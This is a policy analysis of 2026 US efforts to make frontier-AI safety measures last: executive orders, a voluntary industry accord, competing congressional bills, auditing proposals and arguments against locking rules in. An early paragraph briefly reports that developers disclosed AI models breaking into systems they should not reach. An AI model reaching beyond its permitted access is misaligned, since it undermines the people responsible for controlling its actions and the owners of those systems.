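Trump's public position on AI did not become stricter as the year went on. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September he brought the heads of leading AI companies to the White House to sign a safety accord.

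Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord includes protections against models getting into systems they should not reach. Several developers had disclosed such break-ins over the summer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves".

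Biden also obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers in July 2023, three months before his executive order. The September promise of independent audits goes further in one way, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required yearly audits. But a company that skips an audit breaks no federal rule. The FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception, although its commissioners now answer to the president.

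The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

On the same day, the president signed the order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of a new era, but the order does not change anyone's duties. Federal statutes still use the old term, so agencies now use one name in their own documents and another when they cite the law. The order still showed results sooner than the other measures, since NIST and its testing centre had both adopted the new term within two weeks.

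On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). It is meant to coordinate policy among the agencies involved. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and two White House offices already handled parts of this work. With Clayton in charge and the NSA deciding which models to review, intelligence officials now have more influence over frontier AI than NIST, which had led the government's testing until then.

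Trump kept changing his tone on AI regulation in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means agreements that companies can leave, which describes nearly everything he had signed that year.

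### What a later president would inherit

Officials wrote the framework, the largest companies accepted it, and the Commerce Department's centre tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release. But the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can tell that a particular model went through the 30-day review only if the developer or an official discloses it. The audits in the accord depend on the companies, and it is unclear whether the public will see the results.

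Trump or any later president can revoke Order 14409 with a signature, as Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump had already gone from lifting controls to imposing them. In May 2025 his Commerce Department refused to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Thirteen months later the same department, under the same secretary, cut off every foreign user of an American model, then reversed that decision within three weeks. The 2024 elections explain the first of these decisions but none of the later ones, which followed from a new kind of model, a telephone call and a report of a security flaw.

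Secrecy makes the new arrangements easier to abandon than Biden's were. NIST's published testing guides outlived the 2023 order, but the 2026 framework could lapse without being revoked if officials stopped asking for models. The public might not notice for months. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order, argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results on trust in institutions alone.

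Two things may help the testing last. The NSA has its own budget and its own reasons to learn which models can break into computers, so it could continue testing with the companies' consent even without the order. The order also has fewer committed opponents than Biden's had. Democrats in Congress have mostly criticized its secrecy and unpredictability, and Representative Lori Trahan wants the work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A Democratic president taking office in January 2029 would therefore be more likely to move the testing out of the NSA than to end it.

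## Proposals to make safety measures last, and the case against them

Members of Congress and outside researchers have proposed several ways to put frontier model testing on a firmer basis than a presidential order, but none had become law by early December 2026. Critics doubt that AI rules should be hard to change, since a later government may have good reasons to change them or may misuse the powers it inherits.

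### Writing the testing centre into statute

The most modest proposal has advanced furthest. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the Commerce Department's testing centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An early text from the House Science Committee (2026) required the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within 60 days. A committee version dated six days later gave the secretary three months to appoint a director with suitable experience.

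If the centre were established by statute, a Commerce secretary could not close it or replace its mission without a vote in Congress. Lewis found that a statute is associated with about half the risk of closure. A statute might also help the centre recruit testers, because they would be joining an office that the next secretary couldn't abolish.

But the centre's troubles in 2026 had little to do with the threat of closure. The secretary would still appoint the director, and an official who appoints a director can ordinarily dismiss one, so such a statute would probably not have saved Collin Burns's job. It would not have stopped the White House from halting publication unless Congress had also included a duty to publish.

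### Three bills for a federal regulator

Other bills would give the government power over developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

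| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules on release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any release | Models must meet government standards |
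| Stage in December 2026 | Proposed in November | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act, the most far-reaching proposal, would let the testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in AI development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If injured people could sue developers directly, the liability rule would remain effective under a Commerce secretary who opposed it.

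Timing is a serious weakness. The secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill after 20 July 2027, they would begin under the next president. A new government would then inherit duties that companies had not yet spent money to meet, which is also what made the EU's high-risk rules easy to postpone.

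All three bills would also place the regulator under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced together, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a new under secretary to write the rules, receive incident reports and license private evaluators, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would have had 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, less than half the median time for a federal rule. A later under secretary could rewrite those requirements by the same procedure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the bill did little to establish the office and did not require the Senate to confirm its head.

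The July bill was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan are still talking, but he has not formally joined her revision, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

An older Senate bill, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for testing at the Energy Department before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

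### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms (Miller 2026, *Balance of power latest*) and will control Congress from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Committee approval had meant little anyway, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

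The new majority will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and it will write the first drafts of spending bills. It can also issue subpoenas, including for the White House's unpublished testing framework. It can't pass an AI law alone. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, so they will still need Republicans to reach 60 votes, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In November, Trump said he opposed any form of robust regulation.

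Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority. Trump could still veto an AI bill, and any AI statute that did pass would lose its main protection against the next Republican majority.

Codifying the testing centre with a larger budget therefore looks the most achievable of these proposals, perhaps as part of a defence or spending bill that both parties need. A licensing system probably has to wait for a new president, or for an incident serious enough to change the current president's mind. Democrats have not yet agreed on a single plan either. Ted Lieu, the vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, said in June that its AI commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year (860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*).

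### Money for several years ahead

Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032, double its current budget and about a quarter of what Britain spends on its institute. He offered two amendments, to raise this to $100 million a year and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want an argument about it to endanger the bill.

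A multi-year budget lets an office offer researchers jobs that last past the next election. But a multi-year authorisation only permits spending. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, normally each year, and it could appropriate $10 million or nothing. Funding would be more secure if Congress appropriated several years' money at once, as Canada did for its AI safety institute, or funded an agency from a source outside the annual budget.

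The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, shows the limits of the second method. Congress financed it from the Federal Reserve so that it would not need annual appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head declined to request its next payment. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Outside funding protects an agency when Congress forgets it or wants to save money, but not when the president and Congress both want it smaller.

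### The same duty in several places

Because California, New York and Illinois impose similar duties on AI developers, a developer may remain bound by them even if one state repeals its law. Federal bills could also set a minimum that states may exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomed the room it would leave for her state. If a later president stopped enforcing the federal rules, state attorneys general could still enforce their states' laws.

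Opponents object to the cost of differing state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary, argues that a federal framework is worth having only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Overlap between the states' frontier AI laws reduces that cost and makes each law harder to undo, benefits that are lost if each state invents its own rules.

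Having safety laws in several states gives less protection than the number of states suggests, because one act of Congress could override them all. Suppose three states each have an independent 20 percent chance of repealing their law over the next decade. The chance that all three laws disappear is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that Congress preempts all three, the chance of losing them all rises to about 21 percent, almost entirely because of preemption. A fourth or fifth state would barely change that figure unless it also made preemption less likely, as a Republican state might. Congress cannot override foreign requirements such as the EU's, but these help Americans only where developers apply the same practices in the United States.

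### Outside evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, will erode neutral technical oversight by agencies. It proposes that Congress have the government supervise private evaluators instead, because a new president can dismiss a regulator but not an employee of a private auditing firm.

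The proposed clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers could opt into a fee system that would fund audits, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each developer. At present a developer either tests its own models or picks the firm that does, and a firm that wants another contract has reason to be lenient. Assigned auditors would not depend on the developer for their next contract. Once auditing became an established profession, auditors would also have a financial reason to oppose a later government that tried to end the audits, which is the kind of support that Patashnik thinks protects a reform.

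Demand for outside safety auditors may grow soon. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire them by 31 December 2026, and that Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff had already argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law making every company accept them.

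The plan's weak point is the body that accredits the auditors. The federation compares its plan to financial auditing, in which a board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the firms that audit public companies. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the protection against dismissal that Congress had given the board's members, and the commission has since been able to dismiss them at will. A president who controlled an AI clearinghouse could likewise appoint leaders who accredited lax firms or dropped strict ones. The fees are also a problem, because a developer with something to hide could decline to opt in.

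Licensing can also protect auditors from lawsuits and public scrutiny. The July FRONTIER Act would have given licensed evaluators broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). Their reports to the government would have been exempt from public records requests. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since the reports could describe how to misuse a model. But if only the under secretary can read an audit, its effect depends on what that official does with it. Nat Purser of the auditing nonprofit AVERI nonetheless called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its audit provisions, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Technology companies had complained about the audit and data-sharing rules in the previous draft, according to Washington Examiner's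 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Safety as national security

Supporters of testing have increasingly described it as a matter of national security, partly in the hope that both parties will want to keep it. There is some evidence that this works. Britain's institute put "security" in its name and kept nearly all its work, Trump's June order assigned testing to the NSA, and a Republican-led committee voted unanimously for a centre with "security" in its name. Security agencies also have large budgets that they rarely lose after an election.

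Presenting a policy as a national security measure does not guarantee that it will last. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep advanced chips and model weights from adversaries, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it within four months of taking office. The Biden and Trump administrations agreed that China was a threat but disagreed about whether the rule helped.

The security label also changes what the government tests and who learns the results. Trump's order, for instance, set up classified tests of cyber abilities alone. Testing offices in both countries have stopped covering harms that security agencies don't consider their business, such as discrimination. A security programme may therefore last longer than a public one but give people fewer ways to know whether it still does anything.

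### Whether legal form decides how long a protection lasts

Many of these proposals assume that a measure lasts longer in a stronger legal form. In a November 2026 paper on how governments oversee their own use of AI, Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". They separate rules that let a government keep track of its AI systems, such as inventories, from recourse, which lets a person learn that AI affected a decision, challenge that decision and have it corrected.

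Their cases come from three jurisdictions. In the United States, agencies' inventories of AI uses began with an executive order and lasted through changes of president, while the notice and opt-out rules in Biden's 2024 memo lasted about a year. The EU wrote recourse into legislation, which took a long time to make but which they consider durable. Canada's recourse rests on a Treasury Board directive that the executive can amend, and its proposed AI act lapsed.

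The American case fits poorly with the conclusion that a measure's legal form determines whether it lasts. Biden's memo contained notice, opt-out, human review and appeal, and Trump's budget office removed the first two and kept the others. Legal form can't explain the difference, because all four had the same one. Inventories of AI uses had also been required by statute since 2022, so their survival may be better evidence for statutes than for executive action. The Canadian case compares a directive that was in force with a bill that never took effect. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 before they had started, so nobody yet knows how well they will last once companies must obey them.

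Gaikwad and colleagues are careful not to overgeneralize their results. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and studied 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. Their national cases come from outside this material. They did not study duties on frontier developers, who can lobby against a rule in a way that a benefits office can't. It is easier to support the narrower claim that legal form determines how much work it takes to undo a measure, and so should matter most when a new government dislikes the measure only mildly and has other things to do.

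The paper also describes a risk in the easier proposals, which it calls "legitimacy before protection". Visible steps such as inventories and published plans may build trust before anyone has an enforceable right, and legislators may then treat AI as already governed. The researchers have not shown that this happens, but they name dates in North Carolina's plan that could be used to test it. A codified testing centre might pose the same risk if legislators took its existence as a reason not to pass a law that puts duties on developers.

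### The case against making rules hard to change

Rules written now could easily be wrong. Before any of these measures existed, Charlotte Stix observed in *Foundations for the Future* (2021) that experts disagree about how AI will develop and that institutions are hard to change once governments have set them up, so early choices may constrain later policy as well as help it. For example, if Congress had written Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations into a statute in 2023 with no way to update it, changing it would now take 60 votes in the Senate, even if it were a poor measure of what models could do.

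Stix also argues for building institutions early, since governments facing a sudden change tend to use what they already have because it is quicker. When Anthropic's Mythos models alarmed officials in 2026, the government still had a small centre with two years' experience of testing.

A second objection is that making safety measures last can be undemocratic. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and its candidate won. If the order had been a statute, 41 senators could have kept it in force anyway. People who accept Chief Justice Roberts's argument that voters should be able to change how the executive governs will find this hard to justify for a technology that affects everyone. However, the filibuster protects nearly all federal law in the same way. The objection is stronger against measures designed to constrain a particular opponent, such as funds placed outside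 the annual budget.

But when one government changes course, it can leave the next with less freedom to do so. If one administration lets developers publish the weights of a dangerous model, its successor cannot get the weights back, even if it restores every rule. Elected governments therefore have an interest in some limits on their predecessors, as well as in being free from such limits themselves.

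The third objection is that a later government will inherit whatever powers a safety law creates. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation. A government that can require approval for every release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, would have a much simpler way to punish a company. The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers about a year and a half before most of its other provisions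 took effect, though its sponsors promise due process.

Careful procedures may not solve this, and *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to argue that they can even make it worse. The model covers governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. First, a government sets up safeguards. Next, agencies adopt AI and, to make its decisions defensible, write stable criteria for which actions pass review and which get flagged. Finally, a new executive, who is autocratic with probability δ and democratic otherwise, inherits the whole system.

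Written criteria and good records deter an autocrat from breaking the law openly, because outsiders can see the violation. But they also show insiders exactly what is allowed, so officials can revise a request until it passes, and every step will look lawful. Peterson finds that once open violations are rare, reforms that add both auditing and standardisation can increase the danger, because they make the system easier to learn. Later democratic governments may then struggle to remove the procedures.

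The same could happen to a licensing law for frontier models. Suppose the law lists five tests and lets a developer resubmit after failing. A hostile secretary could give one company's model to the most aggressive testers and let a friendly company try repeatedly, and the paperwork for both would be complete. Peterson's argument is theoretical, and it applies once a government has stopped breaking rules openly. The United States had not reached that point in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users with an unpublished letter and no public explanation. A written standard and a right of appeal would probably have made that harder. Peterson does not oppose audits or standardisation, but wants safeguards on who can probe a system repeatedly, along with outside review and remedies.

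### Expiry dates, movable thresholds and the right to know

The usual answer to the fear of bad early rules is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Under the Great American AI Act, the preemption of state laws would have expired after three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The act's whistleblower protections had no expiration date, but the July FRONTIER Act dropped them, a change criticized in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

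A sunset clause suits a power that people fear better than a duty they want to keep, because the law expires if legislators do nothing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share data on attacks, had support in both parties but lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. Congress revived it only in November. A review clause avoids this problem because it requires legislators or an agency to reconsider the law by a certain date but keeps the law in force if they don't act. An AI law could use both, with an expiry date for emergency powers to halt a model and a review date for the duty to report tests.

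Congress could also put the duty in the statute and let an agency decide which models it covers. For example, the law might require developers to test their most capable models and report the results, with the Commerce Department setting the threshold for coverage every two years. The department could then update the threshold as the technology changed, without needing 60 votes in the Senate. But a secretary who opposed the law could raise the threshold until no model met it. Legislators could guard against that by writing in a starting threshold that applies until the department replaces it, and by requiring the department to publish evidence for any change. A court could then review the department's reasons if someone affected was able to sue.

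The most promising approach may be to protect the government's collection of information, such as test results, more firmly than any particular limit on AI. Unlike a limit, collecting test results doesn't commit later governments to one view of how dangerous AI is. A president who thinks the risks are exaggerated loses little by receiving the results, and a successor who disagrees will have a record to work from. A duty to report this information is also less tempting to abuse than a power to stop releases, though a government could still use confidential data to harass a company or favour its rivals.

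Safety reports offer little protection if they go only to an official who doesn't want them. The reports on internal risks that developers send California are confidential, as evaluators' reports would have been under the July FRONTIER Act. A stronger design would send the same report to several recipients who answer to different people, such as the Commerce Department, both parties' leaders on the relevant congressional committees, and the states that require it. It would also publish a version without the dangerous details. A new president could then tell the department to stop reading the reports, but the other recipients would still have them.
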